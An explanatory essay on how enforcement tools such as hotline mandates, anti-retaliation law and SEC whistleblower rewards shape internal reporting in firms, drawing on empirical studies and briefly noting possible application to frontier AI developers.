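# How outside enforcement changes internal reporting and compliance in firms, and what would carry over to frontier AI developers

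## Internal reporting, outside enforcement and how researchers measure the link

Internal reporting means that an employee tells someone inside the firm about suspected misconduct, whether a manager, a compliance officer, the board or the staff of a hotline. Telling a regulator, a prosecutor or a court is external reporting. Internal reports feed a firm's compliance system, which consists of the staff, rules, controls, audits and reporting channels it uses to try to prevent and find its own violations. Governments try to influence these systems from outside through inspections, penalties, payments to informants, leniency for firms that confess, and laws against retaliation (firing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for reporting).

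Much of the evidence on how firms respond comes from three fields of US law. Securities law governs what companies with publicly traded shares tell investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces it. A typical violation is a false set of accounts. Healthcare fraud consists mostly of false bills to public insurance programmes such as Medicare. The government recovers the money under the False Claims Act, which also lets a private person, often an employee, sue on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery (a qui tam suit). Environmental law limits what industrial plants release into air, water and soil, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state agencies inspect the plants. Environmental crimes and fraud were the most common offences among the 110 organisations that federal courts sentenced in fiscal 2025, at 37% and 23%, according to the U.S. Sentencing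 Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*.

The same tools may soon apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who judge compliance systems at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", its term for advanced AI. Whether experience from older industries transfers depends on which outcome is meant: whether a firm has a reporting channel, whether people use it, or whether misconduct falls. A law can put a hotline in every firm without getting people to use it or reducing misconduct.

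### The path of a report

In an invented case, an accounts clerk at a medical device maker notices that the firm pays a hospital doctor a monthly consulting fee, but she can find no record of any consulting. She may be wrong, since there could be a contract she has not seen. She can keep quiet, tell her manager, use the firm's hotline, or go to a regulator or prosecutor.

Employees who see wrongdoing can have several reasons to keep quiet. U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, a review for anti-corruption practitioners, lists retaliation, loyalty to the organisation and the reputation of reporters as "snitches" among the usual obstacles. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* raises the possibility that employees also think reporting is futile because management will not act. Outside enforcement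 can affect the decision to report. A law against retaliation makes speaking up less risky, at least if employees believe a court would enforce it, and a whistleblower reward, usually a percentage of the money the government collects, gives them something to gain.

If she does speak, she is likely to go to her manager first. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, collects cases of fraud against employers from its members. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), direct supervisors were the most common first recipients, at 32%, when whistleblowers did not use a formal channel. A manager can quickly clear up an innocent case, but may also be the person who approved the fees. Stubben and Welch (2020) explain in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* that, partly for this reason, some employees will report only if they can stay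 anonymous. A conversation with a manager may also leave no written record, in which case nobody higher up and no researcher counts it.

A hotline is a telephone, web or e-mail channel, often anonymous, for reporting a problem without going through a manager. A legislature can require companies to have one. Prosecutors who are already investigating a company can also consider how well its hotline works when deciding how to treat the company. Under the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), they ask whether the company has an anonymous channel, how it publicises it, whether anyone has used it, and whether the company tests that employees know about it and feel comfortable using it.

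Someone then has to decide whether to investigate the clerk's report and who should do it. This process can fail without anyone breaking a rule. The sales director may choose the investigator, the report may go unexamined for eight months, or the investigator may ask the doctor whether he did the work and accept his answer without checking. Prosecutors working from the guidance look for independent, qualified investigators and for deadlines. They also ask whether the company ever tests its hotline, for instance by tracking one report from start to finish. If a firm has a well-designed hotline but doesn't act on the reports, it has a paper programme, a compliance system that exists in documents but does not work in practice.

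If the investigators confirm that the fees were bribes, the matter goes to senior management and, if it is serious, to the board or its audit committee, though it does not always get that far. In the ACFE data, management learned of the fraud in 64% of cases, the board of directors in 25% and law enforcement in 27%. Directors who learn of the bribes can stop the payments, discipline the people involved and repair the controls. They can also choose self-disclosure, in which a firm reports its own violation to the regulator, usually for a smaller penalty.

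The device maker Balt told the Justice Department about bribery that its internal investigation had uncovered. The bribery involved a physician at a French hospital and was meant to ensure that the hospital bought Balt's devices. According to Guidepost Solutions' *The DOJ's New Corporate Enforcement Policy*, Balt came forward while its investigation was still running, and its cooperation included identifying the individuals involved. The department declined to prosecute the company on 17 March 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Two people associated with Balt still faced indictment.

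The government can act without waiting for the board. An inspector or auditor may find the payments, and the clerk may take her evidence outside the firm if she hears nothing for six months.

### Five routes of influence

The most familiar way outside enforcement improves compliance is deterrence, the fall in violations that occurs because firms or managers expect to be caught and punished. If a violation is worth $1 million to a firm and the penalty is $5 million, the violation is profitable as long as the chance of punishment is below 20%. More inspectors raise that chance, and larger penalties lower the break-even point. The calculation is less simple in practice because the manager who gains from a violation often doesn't pay the penalty. A manager's bonus may depend on this quarter's sales, while the fine falls on shareholders years later.

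A firm that knows an employee could report to the SEC for a reward, or file a qui tam suit, has a reason to respond properly when she first reports internally, even if she never goes outside. The outside option can also reduce internal reporting, if employees skip the hotline and go straight to the government. Appel (2026) reported in *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* that the Justice Department's fraud division is to create its own whistleblower programme, which may give more employees this option.

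Firms that police themselves can get lighter penalties, which changes what the board stands to lose. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a court sets a base fine and then calculates a culpability score, which determines the minimum and maximum multipliers for that fine. An effective compliance system lowers the score. Since March 2026 the Department of Justice has gone further and declines to prosecute companies that disclose, cooperate and remedy the wrong, absent certain aggravating circumstances. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that a company that cooperates and remediates but narrowly misses the terms can still get a penalty reduction of 50–75% and avoid an outside monitor. The policy also affects how firms handle internal reports because, according to Ogletree Deakins, a firm that receives one has 120 days to disclose if it wants to escape prosecution.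 The EPA offers plants a similar bargain under its Audit Policy.

Direct mandates order firms to build channels instead of giving them incentives to do so. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 imposed such a mandate on US listed companies, and a 2019 European Union directive, which U4 summarise, obliges organisations with 50 or more staff to set up internal channels and protection policies. A mandate can ensure that a channel exists, but it has much less influence on whether anyone uses it. Stubben and Welch raise the possibility that firms install a system to comply and never promote it.

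A firm can also respond to enforcement with evasion, hiding information instead of fixing the problem. One easy method is not to tell staff about the hotline. NAVEX, which sells hotline systems, describes executive teams whose stated goal was zero reports, which any firm can achieve by keeping employees unaware of the system or uncomfortable with it. Managers have a legal motive too, since an opponent in a lawsuit could subpoena stored reports. Nyreröd, in *Corporate Wrongdoing and Whistleblower Regimes*, argues that wrongdoers can use rewards and threats to dissuade whistleblowers even where the law protects them, with tools that include hush money and non-disclosure agreements. Heavier penalties make hiding more valuable, so they can lead some firms to conceal wrongdoing even as they deter it in others.

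### Why report counts are ambiguous

Researchers often have to work with the number of internal reports, because hotline operators record it. The trouble is that the number is a product of two things:

reports = incidents of misconduct × share of incidents that someone reports

The number of hotline reports depends on both how many incidents occur and what share of them employees report, so the count alone can mislead. Suppose a firm has 100 incidents in a year and employees report 30% of them, which produces 30 reports. After a reform, there are 60 incidents and employees report 50%, which again produces 30. Misconduct has fallen by 40% and employees are much more willing to report it, but an analyst with only the report count would conclude that the reform did nothing. If incidents had stayed at 100 while the reported share rose to 50%, the count would have risen to 50 and the firm would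 have looked worse. If incidents had stayed at 100 and retaliation had cut the share to 10%, the count would have fallen to 10 and the firm would have looked better.

Real hotlines also receive mistaken and frivolous reports. Stubben and Welch mention underperforming employees who expect to be fired and file a complaint to gain legal protection as whistleblowers. Advertising a hotline better may attract more mistaken and frivolous reports as well as more true ones. Hotlines also take complaints about harassment and workplace safety, so a rise in total reports may have nothing to do with fraud.

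Boards disagree about what a rise in internal reports means. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch describe some managers who treat any increase as a sign of more trouble, and others who assume that every firm has trouble and that reports show how much of it the firm notices. Vendors prefer the second view. The median organisation in NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, a record and nearly 5% more than the year before, and NAVEX attributes the rise to stronger reporting cultures. That may be right, but the rise could also reflect more misconduct. Fear can also affect the number of reports. *Whistleblowing* (2026), a commentary on the same data, notes that earlier periods of economic uncertainty often brought fewer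 reports because employees did not want to draw attention to themselves.

Separating the number of incidents from the share that gets reported takes a second source of information. Researchers can ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they saw misconduct and whether they reported it, which gives a rough estimate of the share reported. Unannounced inspections or random audits can provide an estimate of the number of incidents without relying on staff being willing to talk. The proportion of reports that investigators confirm helps a little, though it also depends on how thoroughly they investigate.

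### Comparing firms that a rule affects with firms it does not

Even with a good measure of misconduct, a before-and-after comparison can mislead, because other things change in the meantime. Difference-in-differences is the standard remedy. It compares the change over time in firms a rule affects with the change in similar firms it does not affect. Say a new rule covers listed companies and leaves private ones alone. Violations per 100 listed companies fall from 20 to 12, a drop of 8. Over the same years violations at private companies fall from 18 to 15, a drop of 3 that the rule cannot explain. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

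(12 − 20) − (15 − 18) = −5

The calculation assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule, though they can start at different levels. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in the years before it and look for other events that affected only one group. They also worry about spillovers, because the estimate will be too small if private companies improve their practices in the expectation that the rule will reach them next.

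Hotline data from Europe allow a rough version of this comparison. ASIS International reported that median reports per 100 employees at European organisations rose from 0.53 in 2022 to 0.63 in 2023, as the EU directive took hold. The exception among the countries it covered was the United Kingdom, which had left the EU and is not subject to the directive. One country is a weak comparison group, and even a perfect comparison of report counts would not show whether people had become more willing to report or had more to report.

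Researchers can also find comparable firms in other ways. They can match each affected firm with an unaffected one of similar size, industry and past record, but only on characteristics recorded in the data. A legal threshold allows a closer comparison, because organisations with 49 and 51 employees should be much alike except that the EU directive applies only to the larger one. Random assignment, as when an agency draws lots to decide which plants to inspect, is stronger still, but the agency has to agree to it.

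### Hidden fraud and firms that differ from the start

The number of frauds that come to light is a poor measure of misconduct for all of these designs, for much the same reason as the report count. Detected fraud equals actual fraud multiplied by the chance of detection, and enforcement is supposed to change both. Suppose 80 of 1,000 firms commit fraud and a quarter of those are caught, so the record contains 20 cases. A reform then cuts the number of fraudulent firms to 60 and doubles the chance of detection to one half. The record now contains 30 cases, an increase of half, even though fraud has fallen by a quarter. Agency budgets distort the record further, since a regulator brings only the cases it can afford, and many securities cases end in settlements that leave the question of guilt undecided.

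Occasionally an event exposes some of the fraud that normally goes undetected. When the Enron scandal brought down the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2001 and 2002, its other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and short-sellers became suspicious of them even though they had done nothing new. Researchers can count frauds that began before the scandal, which the later scrutiny could not have deterred, and compare how many surfaced at former Andersen clients and at other companies. If both groups were equally prone to fraud, the gap indicates how much ordinary scrutiny misses. This gives only an upper limit on the normal detection rate, because even intense scrutiny will not find every fraud.

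Selection is a separate difficulty, because firms choose their compliance systems, and those that choose good ones already differ from the rest. They may be richer, have more scrupulous managers, or have just come through a scandal. In the ACFE data, the median loss from a fraud was $100,000 at organisations with a hotline and $150,000 at those without. Median losses were lower with each of the 18 controls the survey covered, from surprise audits to a code of conduct. An organisation that has one control probably has several others, so the difference in losses for any one control may reflect the combined effect of them all and of the management that adopted them. The survey also contains only frauds that somebody found.

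Enforcers' decisions can also create selection effects. Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organisations in the first thirty years of the organisational sentencing guidelines, and 89.6% of them had no compliance programme, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022). That share may be high because compliance programmes prevent crime. It could also be high even if they prevented nothing, because prosecutors weigh the quality of a firm's programme when they decide whether to bring charges, so firms with good programmes can drop out before sentencing.

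Researchers can measure the effect of a hotline more easily when the law requires firms to have one. If every company of a certain kind must open a hotline by a certain date, the requirement covers careful and careless companies alike, so any later changes are less likely to reflect the kind of firm that would have chosen to open one anyway. Congress imposed such a requirement on listed companies in 2002.

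## The Sarbanes-Oxley hotline mandate

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom ended in two of the largest bankruptcies in US history. Its hotline mandate applied to every listed company, but the act also made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, required yearly assessments of internal controls and set up a new regulator for auditors. If fraud fell afterwards, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the hotlines. Private companies are a poor comparison group because most of them do not publish accounts in the United States. Researchers have therefore studied narrower questions, such as whether a hotline works when somebody tries to use it.

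### What sections 301 and 806 require

Section 301 requires a company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts and outside auditor, to have a procedure for handling complaints about accounting. The committee must also give employees a confidential and anonymous way to raise concerns about "questionable accounting or auditing matters". A company that does not comply can lose its stock exchange listing. Congress left nearly everything else to the companies, including whether to use a telephone line or a website and how quickly to respond. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) notes that regulators, courts and prosecutors added little guidance on design, so practice varied from firm to firm.

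Section 806 protects employees of listed companies from retaliation when they report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud or one of several related frauds, whether to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that inspects workplaces for hazards, also enforces this law, according to the National Law Review. An employee who wins can get her job back, back pay and legal costs, but not punitive damages. Section 806 matters most to people who report only internally, because the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* (2018) that the stronger protection in the later Dodd-Frank Act covers only those who have reported to the SEC.

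Firms had reasons to run hotlines before 2002. Since 1991 the sentencing guidelines have offered a discount for effective compliance systems, which include a reporting channel that employees can use without fear of retaliation. Soltes puts the largest possible reduction at 95%. From 1999 a series of memoranda by deputy attorneys general allowed prosecutors to weigh a firm's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it. A hotline can also help a firm accused of tolerating workplace harassment to show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct the harassment, which may be a defence. Still, in 1994, three years after the discount was introduced, only 51% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, had a hotline of any kind.

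### Testing the hotlines from outside

In 2017 Eugene Soltes, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tried to find out how many of these hotlines worked. He drew 250 firms at random from 685 large and medium-sized US companies in two stock indices. Their average market value was $32 billion, about five times the average for all listed companies. Large firms are more likely to have a dedicated compliance department, so hotlines at listed companies as a whole probably work less well than those in his sample.

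He looked for each firm's hotline in its code of conduct, which the exchanges require firms to publish. He called the telephone lines and followed the web links to see whether a report would get through. He then sent four invented inquiries through the firms' web forms or, where there was no form, by e-mail. Firms with only a telephone line received none, so each inquiry went to only 152 to 164 of the sampled firms. He had planned to use the telephone too, but in a pilot the operators wrote down the same story so differently that firms would not have received comparable reports. Leaving out the telephone probably matters less today, because in the ACFE data for 2026 people sent fraud tips by web form (46%) and e-mail (34%) more often than by telephone (23%).

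| Subject | The invented situation | Firms | No reply within two weeks, or closed without one | Average days to first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | A member of the city council, which influences zoning, wants to use the firm's car park for an event at his child's school | 152 | 9.9% | 5.1 |
| Financial manipulation | A supervisor suggests holding back payment of invoices to balance this quarter's budget | 161 | 7.5% | 4.1 |
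| Harassment | A photograph shows a colleague at a white-supremacist rally with a swastika sign | 164 | 11.6% | 4.2 |
| Discrimination | An employee who does not drink for religious reasons fears losing client work to colleagues who do | 161 | 11.2% | 5.3 |

In each message, he asked the firm for guidance. Firms seldom tell the person who makes an accusation what came of it, but a question invites a reply that an outsider can see. The university's lawyers also worried about liability for false statements, so he worded the messages so that a firm would be unlikely to start a costly investigation. He answered no follow-up questions.

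At 49 firms, or 20% of the sample, there was at least one obstacle to reporting. Hotlines at another 19 firms could not be tested because their details were not accessible to outsiders, for instance because they were behind a staff login. Most of the obstacles were on the web. Twenty links led to a hotline vendor's general page, where an employee would be told to ask her own firm for the right address. One e-mail hotline accepted messages only from company accounts, which identify the sender. At another firm, the woman who answered the telephone said it was a wrong number, then realised her mistake and used caller ID to ring back the caller, who was meant to be anonymous.

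The 20% figure includes both minor problems and outright failures. Soltes classified 16 of the 53 obstacles he found as serious enough to block the channel, so at most 7% of the firms he could test had a blocked channel. Neglect seems a better explanation than sabotage for many of the faults. Obstacles were more common at smaller firms and, oddly, at firms whose characteristics predicted stronger financial controls. Soltes suggests that firms may set up a working hotline and then fail to maintain it. Outside vendors ran more than 90% of both the telephone lines and the web forms, and a client that never tests its own form may not notice when the vendor's page breaks.

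Once a message got through, firms usually answered it. Of 638 inquiries, 64 received no reply within two weeks or had their file closed without a reply. Firms took an average of 4.7 days to send a first reply. This is evidence against the harshest version of the paper-programme critique, that firms create hotlines for legal cover and ignore the messages they receive.

The answers were less reassuring. Most firms asked for more information about the car park, but of the 46 that gave a definite answer at once, 52% approved the favour and 47% refused it. One firm thought it would make the company a good neighbour, while another regarded it as a possible improper payment under its anti-bribery policy. When asked about the invoices, two firms sent the employee to the human resources department, which is poorly placed to examine a firm's accounts. Firms treated the invoice problem as serious in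 18% of replies signed by a named person, compared with 4% of unsigned replies.

He also read what the codes of conduct told employees about anonymity. Thirty-three firms, or 13%, discouraged it, typically by allowing anonymous reports but urging employees to give their names. A firm can have an honest reason to do this, since investigators cannot easily question someone they cannot identify, and malicious complaints are easier to make anonymously. But firms with a worse recent record were more likely to discourage anonymity. The estimated probability rose from 10% for a firm with one recent violation to 17% for a firm with three. The link came from financial violations. Merely having a violation, as opposed to having several, made no detectable difference.

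These figures come from the 2018 draft. The published version, *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), keeps the finding that one-fifth of firms had obstacles and puts the share that did not respond in time at about 10%. The draft's abstract listed the anonymity result first, but the published abstract omits it, so that result deserves less confidence than the other two.

A prompt reply to a polite question about a car park is also weak evidence of how a firm would treat an accusation against its finance director. An audit manager at the security company ADT wrote that its hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year, and that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. One theft scheme prompted more than seven calls over two years, during which the hotline could have passed every part of the field test. The scheme cost the company over $100,000, and he estimated that a proper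 investigation of the first allegation might have limited the loss to $7,000.

### What employees report, and what happens to their firms

Hotlines get a good deal of use. In the NAVEX benchmark for 2025, which covers 2.37 million reports at 4,052 of the vendor's customers, the median was 1.65 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.4 in the vendor's figures for 2016. Morrison (2026), in *Benchmarking*, points out that the benchmark includes only organisations that received 10 or more reports in the year. It therefore leaves out hotlines that get little or no use and cannot show how many there are. Those hotlines are the most likely to exist only on paper, though a small firm can receive few reports even if its hotline works.

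Very few hotline reports concern accounting, the subject Congress had in mind. Stubben and Welch, whose data cover nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms, classified 54.9% as human resources matters such as harassment and discrimination. Business integrity, which includes bribery and falsified records, made up 15.7%, misuse of company assets 11.8%, workplace safety 8.1% and accounting 0.7%. If accounting's share were still the same in 2025, a firm with that year's median reporting rate would receive about one accounting report a year for every 8,700 employees. One such report can be more valuable than thousands of others, but a board that watches only the total number of reports will learn almost nothing about the firm's accounts.

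The same study found that firms with more internal reports later had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and that the amounts were lower too. The published abstract doesn't give the size of these links, but Ethical Systems gives figures for the 2018 draft. A rise in hotline use of one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely firms differ from the average, was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 9.1% less in total settlements. A firm that would otherwise have had 25 pending lawsuits would have about 24. An account of an early version on JD Supra reports settlements 20.4% lower at firms with higher use. The difference between the two settlement figures may be partly due to the time window, because the links were stronger over three years than over one.

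Firms with more reports had fewer lawsuits, the opposite of what we would expect if report counts mainly reflected how much trouble a firm was in. The study is therefore good evidence against treating a busy hotline as a bad sign, but much weaker evidence that getting more people to report would *cause* lawsuits to fall.

Differences in management could produce the same pattern. Suppose one firm has honest managers who listen, so it has 20 incidents in a year and employees report half of them, which makes 10 reports. A second firm of the same size has managers who cut corners and punish complaints. It has 40 incidents and employees report a tenth of them, which makes 4 reports. The first firm will have more reports and probably fewer lawsuits, even if no report ever prevented a lawsuit. The researchers controlled statistically for related characteristics of the firms, but no database records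 whether managers are honest. The expectation of lawsuits could also reduce reporting, if firms discourage written complaints that their opponents might obtain.

Fines and lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of misconduct. A manager who hears of a problem early can correct it or hide it, and either could keep the firm out of court. The early version also found fewer retaliation complaints under section 806 at firms with more internal reports. Those firms may have treated whistleblowers better, or their employees may have felt less need to complain outside the firm.

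An individual report can also increase a firm's legal trouble. The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025) describes a hotline tip at the chemical company Chemours that led to the departure of the chief executive and the chief financial officer. The SEC and the Justice Department then investigated, and shareholders sued, although the company said its internal review had found no material misstatement in its accounts. Shareholders may well be better off when such matters become public, but the executives who decide how prominently to advertise the hotline have different interests.

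NAVEX supplied the study's data and has a commercial interest in the result. Its *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* tells potential customers that firms with active hotlines had 46% fewer negative news stories, and that a modest increase in reporting could save up to $8 million. This interest doesn't make the finding wrong, and the article appeared in a leading peer-reviewed journal. But other researchers cannot repeat the analysis unless NAVEX gives them access to the data, and even the original researchers had no access to the text of the reports. A more convincing test would need a change that makes employees more willing to report for reasons unrelated to how well their employer is run.

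### When losing a job costs less

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, used unemployment insurance to test whether fear of losing income keeps workers quiet. If it does, more of them should speak up after benefits rise. States set the benefits, and a large increase makes dismissal less costly for workers at good and bad employers alike.

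Employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator about individual facilities after large benefit increases. More violations and penalties followed, which suggests that many of the extra complaints had substance and did not simply come from disgruntled workers with less to lose. The effects appeared mainly at firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. This supports the explanation that workers had been afraid to complain, since a general increase in complaining would have been less likely to be concentrated at those firms.

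The study gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than the hotline data, but it concerns a different act, reporting safety problems to a regulator. Those reports do not show whether the workers also told their managers. An accountant who suspects fraud may respond less to a rise in benefits, because states cap the payments, which replace only a small part of a high salary. The increase in recorded violations may simply reflect better detection, and it does not show whether employers later made their workplaces safer.

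*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that injury and illness rates fell by 11–13% after state courts limited retaliatory firing. US employers can normally dismiss a worker for any reason. From the 1970s, courts in one state after another made an exception that protected workers who claimed compensation for an injury and, later, whistleblowers. The number of states with some form of this "public policy exception" rose from 15 in 1980 to 42 in 1990. The estimate comes from a difference-in-differences comparison of states that had and had not yet adopted it. The effect appeared within a year and lasted for several years. Compliance with safety regulations also improved, so employers seem to have removed hazards and not just reported fewer injuries.

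Statutory protection had a smaller and less consistent effect, and it reduced injuries more in states where employers faced large penalties for violating it. The court-made exception let dismissed workers sue for punitive damages, which can be very large. Section 806 is a statute without punitive damages, so on this evidence it belongs with the weaker kind of protection. The comparison is only suggestive, because a factory worker's injury is much harder to conceal than a false ledger entry, and some of the safety improvement came through compensation claims, which have no equivalent in accounting.

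A firm cannot easily make up for weak protection by promising that employees who report misconduct will be safe. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which explicit assurances against retaliation had the opposite of the intended effect, possibly because they reminded people of the danger. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that many employees do not know about regulators' whistleblower programmes or are unsure whether anyone will investigate a tip, and better protection from retaliation would not solve either problem.

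### A mandate without inspection

The act made hotlines standard at large listed companies, and most of those that received an inquiry in the field test answered it. The act did much less to keep the hotlines working. An auditor's traditional review of internal controls does not include checking that a hotline works, and Soltes found that regulators had not historically checked either. A company could therefore list a disconnected number in its code of conduct for years and appear to comply with section 301.

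Punishing firms after misconduct has not clearly improved their hotlines. Firms with a recent criminal conviction were, if anything, more likely to have obstacles on their hotlines, even though sentencing normally brings a review of the compliance programme. The link was statistically weak and disappeared when only blocked channels were counted. The guidelines offer leniency to firms whose system was effective when the misconduct occurred, but prosecutors have usually relied on evidence that the firm assembled after it got into trouble, when it had every reason to repair a broken hotline.

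His remedy is for the FBI to call the hotline before prosecutors decide on charges. The same check would be possible wherever a law requires a reporting channel, including at the AI developers that California now requires to have one. It would cost almost nothing and would probably catch most of the mechanical faults, but it would not reveal whether employees know about the hotline or dare to use it. When 21st Century Fox faced allegations that it had ignored a television host's behaviour, it replied that nobody had ever complained about him through its hotline. People familiar with the company said that nobody there had discussed having one. Fox said the hotline had existed for more than a decade but that the company had only recently begun to "highlight" it to staff. To detect that kind of failure, an inspector would have had to ask the employees.

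## SEC whistleblower rewards and the choice between reporting inside and outside

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies an internal hotline. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the financial crisis, ordered the SEC to pay people who bring it information that leads to a successful case. Businesses objected that employees would stop using the hotlines companies had only recently set up.

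### How the awards work

A whistleblower qualifies for an SEC award by volunteering original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects. If the SEC collects all of a $10 million penalty, the whistleblower gets between $1 million and $3 million.

According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year. It received about 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from two people. Excluding those two people's tips, there was roughly one award for every 300 tips. An insider with documents has much better odds, and the awards relate to tips from earlier years, when the SEC received fewer tips. Still, the very large awards that make the news are a poor guide to what an employee can expect.

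Employees do not have to report inside the firm to qualify for an award, but the rules are designed not to penalise those who do. Only original information earns an award, so an employee who spends months on an internal complaint could lose out to a colleague who goes straight to the SEC. Under the 120-day rule, the SEC therefore dates an employee's information from her internal report if she contacts the SEC within 120 days of making it. Suppose an accountant reports a false invoice to her compliance officer on 1 March, a colleague tells the SEC about it on 1 April, and she contacts the SEC on 15 June. The SEC treats her information as if it had arrived on 1 March, ahead of her colleague's. If the firm investigates her complaint and passes its findings to the SEC, she also gets credit for those findings.

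Taking part in the firm's internal reporting system can also raise the whistleblower's percentage. This incentive weakened in December 2020, when the SEC began to presume that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if the award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and nothing counts against her. Where that presumption applies, reporting inside cannot raise the award. The SEC can also cut an award for unreasonable delay or for interference with an internal reporting system. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards for delay and none for interference.

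The Justice Department started its own pilot programme in 2024 and revised it in May 2025. *Whistleblower Programs* (Gershel, 2026) describes awards of up to 30% of the first $100 million in net proceeds that defendants forfeit. The SEC's awards have the same percentage ceiling, but Dodd-Frank also guarantees its successful whistleblowers at least 10%. The department copied the 120-day rule. A firm that wants to escape prosecution also has 120 days to disclose after an internal report, so one complaint to a compliance officer can start a deadline for both the employee and the firm.

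The department generally excludes people who took a meaningful part in the crime, but it now makes an exception for "minimal participants", who are plainly among the least culpable. They may get both an award and an agreement not to prosecute them. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan run a separate scheme that offers only the agreement. It is open only if the department does not already know of the misconduct, so an employee loses the chance if his firm reports it first. Reporting internally could therefore start an investigation that leads the firm to do so. This gives implicated employees a stronger reason to avoid the hotline than any cash award with a 120-day rule does.

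### The crowding-out objection

*Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki 2018) attributes the objection that rewards discourage internal reporting to chief executives, in-house lawyers and two of the five SEC commissioners of the time. British financial regulators rejected rewards partly for the same reason. Critics wanted the SEC to pay only employees who had first reported internally, but the SEC refused.

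The first argument for the objection is that internal reports can stop harm sooner. A compliance officer can act on a suspicion and stop a payment or correct an account before much harm is done. A regulator has thousands of tips to choose from and wants specific, credible evidence, which an employee may need weeks or months to collect. Regulators also mainly punish past misconduct. If a reward persuades an employee to build a case for the SEC without telling her firm, the fraud continues while she builds it.

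The award also grows with the penalty, which gives employees a reason to delay reporting. Suppose an accountant notices that a sales team is recording revenue too early. If she tells the finance director and he corrects it, there is no penalty and so no award. If she waits two years and the scheme ends in a $20 million penalty, her share is between $2 million and $6 million. The 120-day rule does not remove this incentive, because it protects her place in line for an award, and there is no award if the firm fixes the problem. The SEC can penalise unreasonable delay, but it cannot easily tell when she first became suspicious.

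A firm that receives fewer reports may spend less on investigating them, which would give the remaining employees less reason to use the hotline. On this view, a government could gain some good cases but lose many more early corrections that nobody outside the firm hears about. There is evidence that accounting fraud fell under the programme, but this would not refute the claim about internal reporting, because fear of the SEC could deter enough misconduct to reduce it overall even if employees reported less internally.

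### Hotline volumes and award recipients

A 2012 survey of internal auditors suggests that SEC rewards did not cause a large drop in tips to company hotlines. The Institute of Internal Auditors conducted it about a year after the programme took effect. Treasury & Risk reported that 84% had seen no change in the number of hotline tips, 11% had seen an increase and 5% a decrease.

The survey rules out a general move away from hotlines, which was never very likely. It provides little evidence about accounting fraud, because so few internal reports concern accounting (0.7% in Stubben and Welch's data). If every accounting report had moved to the SEC, total volume would have fallen by less than 1%, and an auditor could honestly have answered that nothing had changed. The survey was also conducted early, when few employees had seen anyone collect an award, since the SEC paid its first in 2012.

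Supporters of the programme more often cite figures on the people who won awards. The SEC (2017) reported that almost 83% of the recipients who were current or former employees had raised their concerns inside the firm before going to the agency, or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. An employee who said nothing internally because her boss was involved in the fraud would also count towards the 83%. The figure describes fewer than 30 employees, since the SEC had paid only 46 people by then and about 62% of them were insiders of any kind.

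Most people who won SEC awards had first told someone at work or believed that the right people knew, even though the rules allowed them to go straight to the SEC. This is not what the crudest version of the objection predicts. Most employees who brought qui tam suits had also complained internally first.

The 83% figure covers only award recipients. It leaves out employees who had no reason to go to the SEC because their firm fixed the problem after their first complaint, those who went straight to the SEC with too little evidence, and those who kept quiet. The SEC also has no comparable figure from before the programme, so nobody can tell whether 83% is a rise or a fall.

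The share can be high even if rewards crowd out a lot of internal reporting. Suppose that 400 employees a year used to report securities fraud inside their firms. After the government introduces rewards, 300 still do, 40 go straight to the SEC and 60 say nothing while they collect evidence. The firms ignore 200 of the 300, who then go to the SEC as well. Of the 240 people who have contacted the SEC, 200 (83%) reported inside first, even though internal reporting has fallen by a quarter.

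The share stayed between about 80% and 85% from 2014 to 2020, then fell to just over 75% in 2021, according to the annual report figures collected in Platt's *Going Dark(er)* (2023). The drop is weak evidence for the warning to companies that Cleary Gottlieb's *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* (2022) draws from it. About 60% of the 108 recipients in 2021 were insiders, so a fall from 81% to 75% represents about four people. The SEC also often takes several years to process an award, so many of the recipients had made their choice long before 2021.

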